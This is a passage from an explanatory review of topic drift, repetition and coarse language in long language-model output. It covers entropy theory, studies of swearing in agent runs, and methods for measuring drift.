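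The example leaves out texts that are only partly on their subject, and paragraphs that seem off it but may belong to a subplot. It also keeps the probabilities fixed, whereas self-conditioning would probably make a return less likely the longer the text had been away. An opening that is still in the context window, however, might make a return more likely than 1%. No experiment described here has measured either of the example's probabilities for a real model.

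### Small errors that add up

A model may depart slightly from how people write at each step, even if no sentence is obviously off topic. If each step succeeds with probability p and no mistake is corrected, the chance of t successes in a row is $p^t$. Sinha and colleagues use this to estimate that the chance of completing a task falls to one half after ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, which is about 69 steps when p is 0.99 and 693 when p is 0.999. They offer this only as a rough guide because accuracy per step declined in their experiments.

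Errors could also grow during writing because the model predicts from its own text instead of the human text used in pretraining, and its own text may be slightly unlike anything in the corpus. Braverman and colleagues asked how far a model with a low prediction error could go wrong under these conditions. They measured this by the entropy rate, the average entropy per token in the model's own output.

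Their result assumes that every text has the same length of T tokens and that the vocabulary has M tokens. Let p be the true distribution of human texts and q the model's distribution. The key assumption is that the mismatch between them, which the previous section defined for one token, averages at most ε per token over whole texts:

$$\frac{1}{T}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) \le \varepsilon$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the mismatch for a whole text. The researchers also blend the model with a small share ε of pure chance, in which every sequence of T tokens is equally likely. This keeps any sequence from having a probability so close to zero that it upsets the calculation. Call the blended model q′, its average penalty on human text L(q′), and its entropy rate h(q′). Then

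$$\left|L(q') - h(q')\right| \le \sqrt{2\varepsilon(T+1)}\left(\log M + \frac{\log(1/\varepsilon)}{T}\right)$$

The proof takes three steps. First, errors add up over the text, so the total mismatch can be as large as ε(T + 1). Second, by Pinsker's inequality, the average of any quantity differs between two distributions by at most the largest size of the quantity times the square root of twice the mismatch. Third, the quantity here is the penalty for a whole text, which the blending keeps below T log M + log(1/ε). Dividing by T gives the bound.

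For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and an ε of 0.0001, the bound for 1,000 tokens is 4.8 nats. This is loose, since entropy cannot exceed log M, or 10.8 nats. Beyond about 5,000 tokens, the bound exceeds this maximum and no longer constrains the entropy. The result is therefore a worst case rather than a forecast. It shows that good next-token prediction doesn't guarantee good long text, and the entropy could fall as well as rise.

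Braverman and colleagues also give an example in which the worst case happens. A model writes perfectly, except that at each token it has a 1/T chance of switching permanently to random words. This is the two-state example with no way back. The switch happens in about 63% of 1,000-token texts. Allowing for it adds only about 0.001 nats per token to the penalty on human text, so a developer who looked only at the penalty would hardly notice the problem.

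Real models showed a gap between human text and their own long output. GPT-2 had a perplexity of 23.7 on human text, as if it were choosing among about 24 equally likely words at each step, but the corresponding figure for its own long output was 61.2. For three other models of the period, the figure was between 23% and 66% higher for their own output than for human text.

### Larger models and rising entropy

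*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) tested whether the problem shrinks in larger models. It used base models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia families, ranging from about 0.4 billion to 72 billion weights. Each model continued 5,000 examples from each of three datasets: Wikipedia articles, stories from the Reddit forum WritingPrompts, and solutions to programming problems. For each example, the model received 128 tokens of human text, plus the story prompt or programming problem where there was one, and wrote up to 1,024 tokens.

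The researchers compared the entropy of a model's output at each step with the model's average penalty at the same position in human text. The penalty stayed level or fell slightly as human texts went on, but the entropy rose as the models wrote more. In stories and encyclopedia articles, entropy rose at similar rates in small and large models, while in computer code the larger models did noticeably better.

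Cao and colleagues summarize the effect of size with an exponent. For the newer families, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, it was about −0.13 on the two text datasets, so a model ten times larger would have a gap about 26% smaller. On code, the exponent was about −0.35, which would make the gap about 55% smaller. For Llama 2 and Pythia, the exponent on text was around zero, so size made almost no difference.

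Their explanation starts with rare words. In a simplified model of the process, a text derails for good once it contains a token that the model met only once in training. More training data makes the old rare tokens familiar but brings in new ones. If the frequency of the i-th most common token is proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, the chance of drawing such a token after training on m tokens shrinks roughly as

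$$m^{1/\alpha - 1}$$

For the stories, α is 1.114, which gives an exponent of −0.10. At that rate, reducing the gap tenfold would take ten billion times as much data. Code has fewer rare tokens, with an α of 1.5, and its predicted exponent of −0.33 is close to the measured one. The agreement is encouraging, but it rests on only three datasets. Also, a real model doesn't derail permanently at every unfamiliar word.

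Asvin G. and Lindsey found a more gradual mechanism in Llama-3.1-70B. The model's uncertainty about the next token tended to rise when the latest token was more surprising than expected given the model's prior uncertainty, and to fall when the token was less surprising. Changing the model's internal representation of surprise also changed its uncertainty, so the link is more than a correlation. However, the entropy of the base model's output stayed roughly level at a temperature of 1, whereas Cao and colleagues report an increase. The finding of level entropy comes from only 20 continuations, while Cao and colleagues used 5,000 per dataset, so the larger study deserves more weight.

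Rising entropy is evidence of growing disorder, but it does not by itself measure a change of subject. Cao and colleagues print samples from Qwen2.5-14B. One, with an entropy of 5.0 nats, began with flavors of drink and went on to a maple syrup recipe, home-grown lemons and Nashville, which looks like drift. Another, at 7.6 nats, was mostly broken characters and scraps of web code and had no subject. If Marta's story turned into a clear, well-organized article on property tax, its entropy could be ordinary despite the change of subject.

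### What instruction tuning changes

Chat assistants regularly give long, coherent answers, which seems at odds with these results. Cao and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that tuning generally lowered the entropy of the output, sometimes below the level that would match human text. Tuning also raised the penalty on human text, and lowering the temperature had the same two effects. Both make the output steadier but less varied by concentrating probability on fewer continuations. Cao and colleagues prove that a method could in principle avoid this trade-off, but it is far too slow to use.

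Llama 3 was an exception, since tuning appeared to make its mismatch worse. The researchers suspect that they set up its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, incorrectly. They may well be right, because Asvin G. and Lindsey measured very low entropy in an instruction-tuned model from the Llama 3.1 series. Its median was 0.02 nats on its own chat answers, which means the next token was usually almost certain, but 1.74 nats on web text without chat formatting. The effect of tuning therefore also depends on context.

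An answer can have low entropy and still leave its subject, because an instruction-tuned model that has started on the wrong topic may continue with high confidence. However, these measurements suggest that gradual disorder is a less likely cause of drift in assistants than in base models, and that sameness is a greater risk.

### Repetition as the opposite failure

Repetition is the reverse of drift. Once a sentence has appeared twice, a third appearance is more likely, and each repeat raises the probability of another. The Llama sample with repeated invitations to follow somebody on Facebook is an example of such a loop. Self-conditioning contributes to both drift and repetition, but in a loop it narrows the choice of words until the model writes almost nothing new.

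Arora, O'Donnell and colleagues (2023), in *The Stable Entropy Hypothesis and Entropy-Aware Decoding*, studied both failures in GPT-2 XL, a base model. They gave it the first 256 tokens of Wikipedia paragraphs and had it write 128 more. When the model read human text, the entropy of its next-token predictions, averaged over a few tokens at a time, stayed within a fairly flat band about 2 nats wide. When it wrote using greedy decoding or beam search, which looks for the most probable whole continuation, the entropy collapsed below that band. Well-chosen sampling settings mostly kept it within the band.

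Across the decoding settings, more time below the entropy band correlated with more repetition (0.96), and more time above it correlated with less word overlap between the output and the real continuation (−0.93). Word overlap is a rough test of whether text is on its subject, so the second correlation is the most direct link between high entropy and drift in any of these studies. But it comes from comparing settings, including some with very high temperatures, and a good continuation can use different words from the real one.

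Beam search caused far less trouble in translation and summarization, where the source text keeps supplying new material, than in open-ended stories, where the model has to produce its own. Temperature also matters. In the base model that Asvin G. and Lindsey tested, entropy fell as the text grew longer at low temperatures and rose at a high one. A temperature low enough to prevent disorder can therefore encourage loops, which keep repeating whatever they contain, including any swear words.

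### Where a text tends to go

When a text leaves its subject, the next topic need not be random. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) tested whether texts drift towards certain kinds of content when models repeatedly process them. They started with 20 human-written texts, including scientific abstracts. They gave a model a text and told it to rephrase it, take inspiration from it or continue it, then gave the result to a fresh run of the same model. Each chain had 50 passes, and they ran five chains for every combination of text, instruction and model. The main experiment used six instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama3-70B.

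After each pass, software measured the text's toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length. The researchers then fitted a straight line that predicts the value at the end of the chain from the value at the start:

$$y_{\text{end}} = a + s\,y_{\text{start}}$$

Differences between texts persist when s is close to 1, but all the chains end up in about the same place when it is close to 0. The chains are pulled towards a/(1 − s) with strength 1 − s. The two-state example has the same form. Its s over 50 paragraphs is 0.22, so it is pulled towards one third with strength 0.78.

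The instruction to "continue" produced the strongest pull and "rephrase" the weakest. This fits the idea that a model reverts to its own tendencies when the task leaves open what to write. Higher temperatures strengthened the pull for rephrasing and taking inspiration, but not for continuing, which already gave the model a lot of freedom. For some properties, such as length, the direction varied by model. Texts grew shorter on average when passed through GPT-3.5 and longer when passed through GPT-4o-mini.

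The study did not track topic, so it is evidence of a pull in tone and style but only indirect evidence of a pull in topic. Its chains are also more prone to drift than ordinary writing, because each run's only input was the text from the run before, so the earlier opening was lost each time. When an assistant writes a single long answer, the request stays in its context, so the answer should drift more slowly.

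A single text can also drift into stock material. *Projected Autoregression* found that sampled text often slipped into invented quotations from experts, with attributions like "Dr. X, director of Y". One setting produced 0.48 of these per 100 words, while greedy decoding, which fell into loops, produced 0.09. The paper doesn't trace the phrases to training data, but news articles are a plausible source because such phrases are common in them.

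Toxicity had the strongest pull of the four properties in the telephone game, and the pull was towards zero. Texts that began with rude language lost it within a few passes. Perez and colleagues also compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of two models, Mixtral-8x7B and Llama3-70B. Fine-tuning made the pull stronger but hardly changed where it led, so the base versions also drifted towards clean text. Most web pages contain little toxic language, so a text that drifts towards the average should become cleaner. The chains followed typical texts, so they provide little evidence about the occasional sample that starts swearing and keeps going.

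## Why coarse language appears in long output and repeats

A long text may be more likely than a short one to contain swearing for two reasons. It has more places where a swear word could appear, even if the chance at each place stays the same. The chance itself may also rise as the text goes on. Comparing how many long and short texts contain a swear word can't separate these explanations, but more swearing per page late in a text than early in it would be evidence that the chance rises.

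### More text, more chances

Suppose, as an invented example, that a model has a 0.1% chance of swearing in any stretch of 100 tokens. If the chances are independent, the probability that a text of n stretches contains any swearing is

$$1-(1-0.001)^n$$

If each 100-token stretch independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing swearing, the chance of at least one such stretch is about 1% in 1,000 tokens, 9.5% in 10,000 and 63% in 100,000. A developer who checked only one-page answers might think the model almost never swears, and then find swearing in most of its novels.

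In real text, the chances of swearing in different stretches aren't independent. Requests differ, so a gangster story is far more likely to contain swearing than a recipe, and self-conditioning makes a second swear word more likely after the first. Two variations on the example show how much this matters. In the first, swearing comes in bursts. The text starts clean, each clean stretch has a 0.01% chance of being followed by one with swearing, and each stretch with swearing has a 90% chance of being followed by another. In the second, one text in ten has a 1% chance of swearing in each stretch, and the rest have none.

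| Chance that a text contains any swearing | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent chances | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| Bursts | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| One risky text in ten | 1.0% | 6.3% | 10% |

All three versions average about one swearing stretch in 1,000 over the long run. When the chances are independent, most novels contain some swearing, but usually just one or two stretches. With bursts or risky texts, only about one novel in ten contains any, and that novel has about ten stretches.

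Bursts also make the rate of swearing rise for a while. In the example, the chance of swearing is 0.01% in the first stretch, 0.065% in the tenth and 0.096% in the thirtieth. After that it levels off, as in the two-state example of topic drift. So self-conditioning can produce a rising rate in a text that starts clean, but the rate may stop rising before the end of a novel.

### From one swear word to the next

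In *Leashing the Inner Demons*, Xu, He and colleagues (2022) measured how strongly a coarse opening affects what follows. They used two base models, GPT-2 Large and CTRL, and two sets of 5,000 prompts. The first set came from the story forum WritingPrompts and included requests like "Write a happy story about a dog". The second set contained the most toxic openings in RealToxicityPrompts. The models wrote up to 200 tokens after each prompt, and Perspective scored only the new text.

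When GPT-2 chose among the ten most likely tokens at each step, its average toxicity score was 0.22 after the story prompts and 0.49 after the toxic ones. People wrote the toxic prompts, but a base model continues its own text in much the same way as text written by people, so its own swearing should have a similar effect. The effect is probably smaller in ordinary writing, because the toxic prompts were the worst in a collection that already favored toxic text.

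The effect of the sampling settings depended on the prompt. After story prompts, raising the top-p threshold made little difference until it reached 0.9 for GPT-2 and 0.8 for CTRL, when toxicity increased. Lower temperatures reduced toxicity. Xu and colleagues conclude that toxic words are mostly in the tail of unlikely tokens, which are sampled less often at lower settings. After toxic prompts, the trends reversed because toxic words were now among the most likely. Beam search increased toxicity after these prompts, especially when it compared more candidates.

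Xu and colleagues also say toxicity after story prompts rises when the model can choose from more tokens, but their printed scores don't show a rise from 10 tokens (0.216) to 20 (0.206) or 40 (0.209).

A sampling cut-off may therefore prevent the first swear word but do little to prevent the second. In a calm paragraph about Marta's lamp, the cut-off might exclude "shit" as too unlikely. Once she has said it twice, it could be one of the most likely things for her to say when an oar breaks, and a lower temperature would then make it even more likely. Rude texts soon became clean in the telephone game, but there each pass gave the model a new instruction and so a chance to change the tone.

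Xu and colleagues also raise the possibility that models amplify the toxicity of their corpus. A sample of WebText, GPT-2's training corpus, had an average toxicity score of 0.133, well below the average for the model's stories. They also found that GPT-2 spread its probabilities more evenly over tokens than the corpus did, which would make rare toxic words more likely to appear. However, they compared stories with general web text, and fiction often contains quarrels and threats. Human stories written for the same prompts would have made a fairer comparison.

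Sampling settings alone did not reduce toxicity enough, so the researchers also fine-tuned a small GPT-2 on about 130,000 toxic texts that GPT-2 had written. At each step, the original model supplied its ten most likely tokens, and the program favored those to which the fine-tuned model gave the lowest probabilities. Average toxicity fell from 0.22 to 0.14 on story prompts and from 0.49 to 0.26 on toxic ones. This method works even when coarse words are likely, as long as the ten candidates include something milder. No human readers judged the quality of the stories.

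### Swearing late in long agent runs

Agents often write far more than 200 tokens, and samples of that length can't show what happens in a very long text. Vals AI's *Inkling 2 Small* (2026) examines Thinking Machines Lab's model of the same name. Connor Frank of Vals searched the model's reasoning text and messages in 2,655 runs on 13 benchmarks. A run is one attempt at one task, such as repairing a program, and a step is one turn of the model within a run. The search skipped commands and their results, so swear words in files the agent opened did not count.

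The model wrote "fuck" or a variant of it in 50 runs (1.9%). All 50 had at least 100 steps, and 48 had at least 200. The word appeared in 29 of the 370 runs with 500 steps or more (7.8%), compared with 0.9% of shorter runs. This difference could simply be because longer runs gave the model more chances to write the word.

The position of the swearing is better evidence that the rate rises. Of the 112 steps that contained the word, 95 came in the second half of a run, compared with about half expected at a constant rate. However, two runs that got stuck in loops near the end may account for much of this pattern, since they contained 241 of the word's 316 uses. Each of the other 48 runs had at least one step with the word, so the two stuck runs had at most 64 such steps. Even if all 64 were in the second half, 31 of the remaining 48 would be too, which is a much weaker pattern but in the same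 direction.

In one of the stuck runs, where the task was to find an asteroid's orbit, the model wrote a single reply of more than 500,000 characters, about as long as a novel. The reply cycled through the same few sentences and contained some form of "fuck" 158 times. The model kept looping for another 37 steps, until it filled the context window. In another run, on a program that draws images in a terminal, the model wrote the censored form "F\*CK" 787 times and the full word only five times. Vals left censored forms out of its count, so the total of 316 understates the repetition.

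If uses of the word had been independent and all runs equally long, about 300 runs would have contained it, rather than the 50 that did. Differences in length explain part of that gap, but they can't explain 158 uses in one reply, which looks much more like the bursts in the invented example.

Late swearing may also depend more on the state of the task than on the amount of text. An agent usually spends its first steps reading files and trying the obvious approach, and reaches dead ends later. In one run, the model swore at step 514 of 527, wrote that nothing worked, and submitted its answer twelve steps later. In another, it swore just after finding that its own cleanup command was stopping its jobs. The model also sometimes swore when it seemed to have succeeded, as when it wrote "HOLY SHIT. FINALLY I UNDERSTAND THE TASK." at step 564 of 707.

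The effect of run length is hard to separate from that of the kind of task. The five benchmarks with the longest runs, averaging 338 to 1,180 steps, account for 46 of the 50 runs with swearing but only 790 of all 2,655 runs. Their tasks include rebuilding programs, moving code between systems and solving scientific problems by computer. The model never wrote the word in 850 runs on legal research, tax and finance, but those runs were shorter, and people seldom swear in documents such as tax memos. Vals AI therefore does not claim that length alone drives the swearing.

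### Models that swear early, or in shorter text

Vals AI's later search of many more models weakens the case that output length explains coarse language. *Who Else Gives a F\*ck?* (2026) covers 200,353 runs by 102 models on 21 benchmarks. Frank searched every run on seven public benchmarks and each model's first pass through the other fourteen, most of which were private. This time the main count also included "shit", "wtf", "goddamn" and other swear words.

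Fourteen models wrote at least one coarse word. Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro had the highest rate, at 8.2% of its runs, followed by Inkling 2 Small at 4.8% and MiMo V2.6 Flash at 4.5%. Fireworks' Ember-1 reached 1.8%, and the other ten models 0.5% or less. Only six of the fourteen wrote "fuck", three of them in just one run each.

When MiMo V2.6 Pro swore, it mostly wrote "wtf", which appeared 1,944 times. (Wilton says Vals counts "wtf" as a form of "fuck", but Vals's rules list the two separately.) Half of the runs in which the model swore came from ProgramBench, a test in which an agent receives a finished program and must rebuild it from scratch. It swore in 133 of 198 runs there, typically when its copy behaved differently from the original.

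Unlike Inkling 2 Small, this model swore early. Of the 35 steps in which it wrote "fuck", 24 came in the first half of a run, often within the first few dozen steps. The 35 steps were spread over 27 runs, so one or two loops can't account for the result. This suggests that swearing doesn't build up with length in every model. A failed check may be a more direct trigger than length, since an agent on ProgramBench can run into one almost immediately.

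Comparisons on the same benchmarks also suggest that a long task isn't enough to make a model swear. On Terminal-Bench 4, which tests work in a command-line terminal, MiMo V2.6 Pro swore in 19 of 198 runs. Its predecessor, MiMo V2.5 Pro, released in April 2026, swore in none of 198. On a test of moving code between systems, the newer model swore in 42 of 260 runs and the older one in none of 140. The older model may have written less on each task, but that seems unlikely to explain why it never swore.

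Ember-1 is further evidence against the length explanation. Fireworks made it from Kimi K3, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot, and says it trained Ember-1 to match K3 with about 40% fewer reasoning tokens. Yet swearing appeared in 31 of Ember-1's 1,676 runs, nearly four times the rate for K3 (19 of 3,771). The ratio is rough because the two models may not have attempted the same mix of tasks.

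All of this evidence comes from agents working on technical problems. In a story, characters and genre can call for swearing even when nothing has gone wrong with the writing, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a model would swear in fiction. They are also weak evidence of what users see, because in the graded runs every model except Inkling 2 Small wrote "fuck" only in its reasoning text, not in messages. Messages can still contain swearing, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT has suddenly started dropping a lot more f-bombs lately* describes it in a chat assistant.

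### Longer answers from ChatGPT

In *Comprehensive Assessment of Toxicity in ChatGPT*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2023) tested length more directly by asking an early version of GPT-4 to answer the same requests at different lengths. They wrote 20 prompts that asked for insults in some literary style, such as alliteration. They sent each prompt in three versions: unchanged, with a request for about 100 words, and with a request for about 500 words.

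| Requested length | Average length of answers | Average toxicity score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None given | 20 words | 0.478 | 0.892 |
| 100 words | 74 words | 0.463 | 0.750 |
| 500 words | 528 words | 0.382 | 0.674 |

The longer answers scored lower, contrary to the researchers' expectations. They found no increase with either ten prompts that had previously produced toxic answers or ten chosen at random. To check whether length alone lowered Perspective's scores, they repeated each short answer 25 times and scored the result, which was slightly higher than the original score.

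That check rules out one problem, but it doesn't test insults mixed with milder text. An insult pasted 25 times is insulting throughout, whereas a real 500-word answer may surround its insults with milder sentences, so its score could fall while the number of insults rose. The test also measured toxicity, not swearing, and an alliterative insult like "blithering buffoon" contains no swear word. Finally, 528 words is much shorter than an agent's reasoning text. The result is good evidence against a rapid rise in toxicity over the first page or so, but it doesn't show what happens over fifty pages.

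The same study suggests that, in a chat assistant, the request affects toxicity far more than length does. Zhang and colleagues scored the toxicity of 52,002 GPT-4 answers to a wide range of instructions, and only 13 scored above 0.5. The prompts for those 13 either asked for something abusive, such as an aggressive conversation, or asked a language question about a word like "stupid". Creative writing had the highest average score of any type of task, at just 0.036. The researchers found no clear link between temperature and toxicity, although high settings tended to produce more of the very toxic answers.

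### Whether swearing predicts failure

Press accounts present swearing as a sign that an agent is failing. TechSpot's *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing* (2026) reports a 12% success rate for runs with profanity, compared with 39% for all runs. But Vals's first study lists among its main findings that swearing "doesn't predict failure".

Inkling 2 Small's graded runs failed more often when it wrote "fuck". Of the 48 runs in which it did, 46 (96%) failed, compared with about 75% of all its graded runs. That is 23 failures for every success, compared with about 3 overall. Swearing would still be nearly useless as a warning sign, because 96% of the failed runs contained no swearing at all.

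Task difficulty may also explain the association between swearing and failure. Hard tasks produce long runs, which fail more often and are more likely to contain swearing. Testing whether swearing itself helps predict failure would require comparing runs of similar length on the same task, and neither Vals study reports such a comparison.

The 12% figure probably covers less than TechSpot implies. In its second study, Vals AI reports 33 graded runs in which a model other than Inkling 2 Small wrote "fuck". Of these, 29 failed and 4 (12%) succeeded. If the figure comes from these runs, it leaves out the many runs in which the only swear word was "wtf", including most of MiMo V2.6 Pro's 267 swearing runs. It would also combine models with different success rates in one small group, so the gap between 12% and the 39% for all runs would partly reflect differences between models.

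### Why the newer models swear

All fourteen models that swore came out on or after July 16, 2026. The 44 models released earlier produced no swear words in 60,949 runs. For 23 of them, Vals had too little reasoning text to conclude much. The other 21 each supplied at least 20 million characters, and none swore in their combined 38,080 runs. The newer models wrote far more text, which gave them more chances to swear, but that probably doesn't fully explain the difference. If the 21 older models had sworn in 0.04% of runs, the lowest rate among the fourteen, about 15 of their runs would have contained swearing.

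Most new models still don't swear, as 44 of the 58 released from mid-July on never did either. Swearing also occurred before then. TechSpot mentions a December 2025 bug report in which Anthropic's Claude responded to a broken coding challenge with "fuck this".

Frank told reporters that the cause isn't fully clear. TechSpot reports the working theory that developers now train models on harder tasks, where the models reach more dead ends, and that the language people use at such moments then resurfaces from the pretraining text. Wilton's explanation is training on longer agentic tasks. The Russian news agency ПРАЙМ gives the same explanation in *ИИ начал использовать нецензурную лексику при выполнении сложных задач* (2026), but adds that the exact cause remains unknown.

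This is a conjecture, supported mainly by the release dates. Developers change many parts of training at once. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) credits the model's gains to improvements at every stage, including more efficient pretraining and one large run of reinforcement learning, which is training by rewards. The company's earlier Inkling models never swore in Vals's tests, but any of those changes could be responsible for the difference. Another possible explanation is that the rewards depend only on whether the task succeeds. Reinforcement learning would then do nothing to discourage swearing in the reasoning text, even if the model has learned to answer users politely.

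## Measuring topic drift

Researchers can't detect topic drift with a word list, as they can swearing, so they measure it indirectly. They compare the words, meanings or topics in different parts of a text, or ask people or another model to judge whether the text has stayed on topic.

### Word overlap

The simplest measure compares the words at the start of a text with those at the end. *Projected Autoregression* takes the first and last thirds, keeps only the nouns, verbs and adjectives, and lists the different words in each. If A and B are the two lists, the drift score is

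$$1-J(A,B)=1-\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

J is the Jaccard similarity, the number of words in both lists divided by the number in at least one. The drift score ranges from 0 for identical lists to 1 for lists with no words in common.

Suppose Marta's story opens with "Marta rowed out to the lighthouse at dusk. The lamp was dark." It ends with "By morning the beacon burned again, and she tied her boat below the tower." Each passage has six content words (not counting "was"). They share none, so the drift score is 1, although the story is still about a woman and a lighthouse. Now suppose it ends with "Marta bought a lamp for the dark hall of her flat." Three of this ending's six content words come from the opening, and the two passages contain nine different content words between them. The drift score is 1 − 3/9, or 0.67, which is lower even though this ending leaves the subject. *Quantifying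 non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), which compares repeated answers to one prompt, likewise warns that word-based measures can mistake harmless paraphrase for drift.

*Projected Autoregression* reports scores above 0.88 for every method except greedy decoding, on texts of about 150 tokens. It attributes these scores to the difficulty of staying on topic, but a rough calculation suggests that the short length of the texts could explain them instead. A third of such a text is about 40 words, of which perhaps 20 are different content words. Two lists of n words that share k of them have a Jaccard similarity of k/(2n − k), so the score of 0.906 for top-p sampling means that the lists share three or four words out of 20. The scores of the other non-looping methods range from 0.884, or about four shared words, to 0.966, or about one.

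Two short passages by a person on one subject might share as few words as the models' passages do, since each new sentence normally adds something. The paper has no human texts for comparison, so its scores can't show whether these models drifted unusually far. The scores mostly show that short passages repeat few words unless the model is stuck in a loop.

Comparing the start with the end also misses drift that happens immediately. One of the paper's prompts was "In the summer of 1969, humanity achieved something remarkable when", and one model continued it by writing about bacteria. If a text like that stays on the topic of bacteria, its first and last thirds may match well.

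### Similarity of meaning

An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a trained model produces to represent the meaning of a text. Texts with similar meanings should have similar embeddings, even if one says "lamp" and the other "beacon". The usual measure is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two embeddings u and v:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

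Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. An embedding model would probably place the text about Marta's beacon closer to the opening than the text about her new flat, the reverse of the word-overlap result.

Researchers can measure topic drift by comparing each passage with the prompt or with the passage before it, and the results can be very different. Suppose that each passage's embedding turns 10 degrees from the last, always in the same direction. Neighboring passages then have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but the tenth passage is at right angles to the first and has a similarity of 0. Comparing neighbors catches sudden jumps but misses gradual drift, which comparing with the prompt would catch. However, comparing with the prompt also gives low scores to a story whose plot moves on for good reason.

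A third option is to compare every passage with every other, which shows whether a text returns to its subject. *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems* (2026) cut long model-written texts into 1,000-character chunks and analyzed how their embeddings recurred. Well-known literature and unsolicited manuscripts fell in the same region of the results. The model-written texts fell outside it and more often repeated sequences of similar passages in the same order.

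Embedding models also have length limits. The one used in *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025) processes at most 128 tokens. In one part of the data, 83,886 human-written texts were longer than that, with a median of 523 tokens. The model would ignore about three quarters of a text of that median length, so the researchers made sure their main measure covered the full text.

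Whether a study measures words or meanings can change who appears to drift more. Cao, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text*, collected several years of writing by 412 people and had three models write documents on the same topics and of the same lengths. They measured how far each writer's average moved from year to year. The person moved further than the model in 75% to 85% of pairs when measured by embeddings, but in only 20% to 33% when measured by word use. This is drift between documents rather than within one, but the two measures could also disagree in a study of long stories.

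### Topic proportions

A topic model is a statistical program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together in a collection, and describes each document as a mixture of those groups. It might describe the first third of a story as 80% sea and 20% family, and the last third as 20% sea and 80% family. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares two such sets of proportions, P and Q, with their average, M:

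$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

KL, introduced earlier for whole texts, measures the mismatch between two distributions. As *Repeatability is not recovery* (2025) explains, it can become infinite when one distribution has a zero where the other does not, and comparing each distribution with the average of the two avoids this. With logarithms to base 2, the resulting divergence runs from 0 for identical proportions to 1 for texts with no topic in common. It is 0.28 in the example.

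*Economic Transformation and Cultural Change* (2026) used this measure to trace how the topics of 1,215 French plays changed from year to year between 1700 and 1900. The researchers had to set the number of topics in advance, and chose ten because that brought out the economic themes they were studying. This choice affects the score. A coarser model with a single topic for coastal life, covering both boats and families, would show little change in Marta's story.

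A few dozen words are also too few to estimate topic proportions reliably. A permutation test, which *Unequal Voices* (2025) uses to compare topics in model-written texts about different groups of people, can help rule out chance. For a story, a program would shuffle the passages many times and count how often a random split gave a divergence at least as large as the one between the real beginning and end.

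### Judgments by people and models

Unlike these calculations, a human reader can tell a subplot from a digression. But having people read thousands of long stories is expensive, so researchers often use a language model as the judge and give it a rubric, a list of criteria with a scale for each. In *Deep-Reporter* (2026), the judge scores each section of an article from 0 to 10 on how well it matches its intended description. This method tests directly for drift in any text with an outline. Scoring the text of 247 papers cost about $10.

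Averaging rubric scores can hide topic drift. *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026) scores stories on 16 criteria, including adherence to the prompt, once for each of 14 chapters and once for the finished piece, and then averages the 15 results. A story that follows its prompt for half its chapters and then abandons it can therefore score about the same as one that partly follows it throughout. The overall score weights the criteria equally, so a drop from 100 to 0 on one of them lowers it by only 6.25 points.

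Judge models can also miss topic drift by overrating how closely a text relates to its instruction. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) compared a judge model with human raters on 1,200 continuations. In 176 of them, about 15%, the model rated the relation between the instruction and the text as strong, while people rated it as weak.

The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) describes an analysis of 1,056 stories rated on six criteria, including relevance and coherence. Model ratings agreed well with human ratings on the ranking of story-writing systems, but only moderately or weakly on individual stories. A judge model is therefore better suited to comparing two writing methods over hundreds of stories than to deciding whether a single story has drifted.

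Human readers also disagree with one another. In *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026), ratings by Google's Gemini 3 Flash had an average correlation of 0.44 with the median rating of three human readers, while a reader's correlation with the other two averaged 0.40. In *Spoiler Alert* (2026), readers gave yes-or-no verdicts on predictions about stories. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.46 for short stories and 0.27 for long ones, and it was lowest in the middle of the stories. Neither study measured drift, but tests of drift are most needed for long stories.

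### From correct facts to incorrect ones

The biography test by Spataru and colleagues measures a related decline, in accuracy. A program divided each of 500 biographies into single facts and checked them against Wikipedia. Let $s_i$ be 1 if fact i is correct and 0 if it is wrong. For a biography of N facts, the score is the best result over every possible splitting point k:

$$\max_k\;\frac12\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}s_i+\frac{1}{N-k}\sum_{i=k}^{N-1}(1-s_i)\right)$$

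Because the formula uses the best split, chance can raise the score, especially in short texts. Four facts that alternate between right and wrong score 0.83, because splitting after the first leaves one correct fact before the split and two wrong facts out of three after it. The biographies were much longer, averaging 47 facts after the researchers excluded biographies that were entirely right or entirely wrong. About 40% of the total scored at least 0.75. When the researchers shuffled the facts in each of these, fewer than 2% of the shuffles scored as high as the real order, so the decline in these biographies is very unlikely to be due to chance.

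The score reflects the order of the errors much more than their number. GPT-4 got 54% of its facts right and Falcon-7B 25%, yet both scored about 0.77 or 0.78. The score also doesn't distinguish topic drift from invented facts, because it counts a true but irrelevant fact as wrong. In a biography of the rapper Iggy Azalea, for example, the statement that Mariah Carey is a singer counts as an error.

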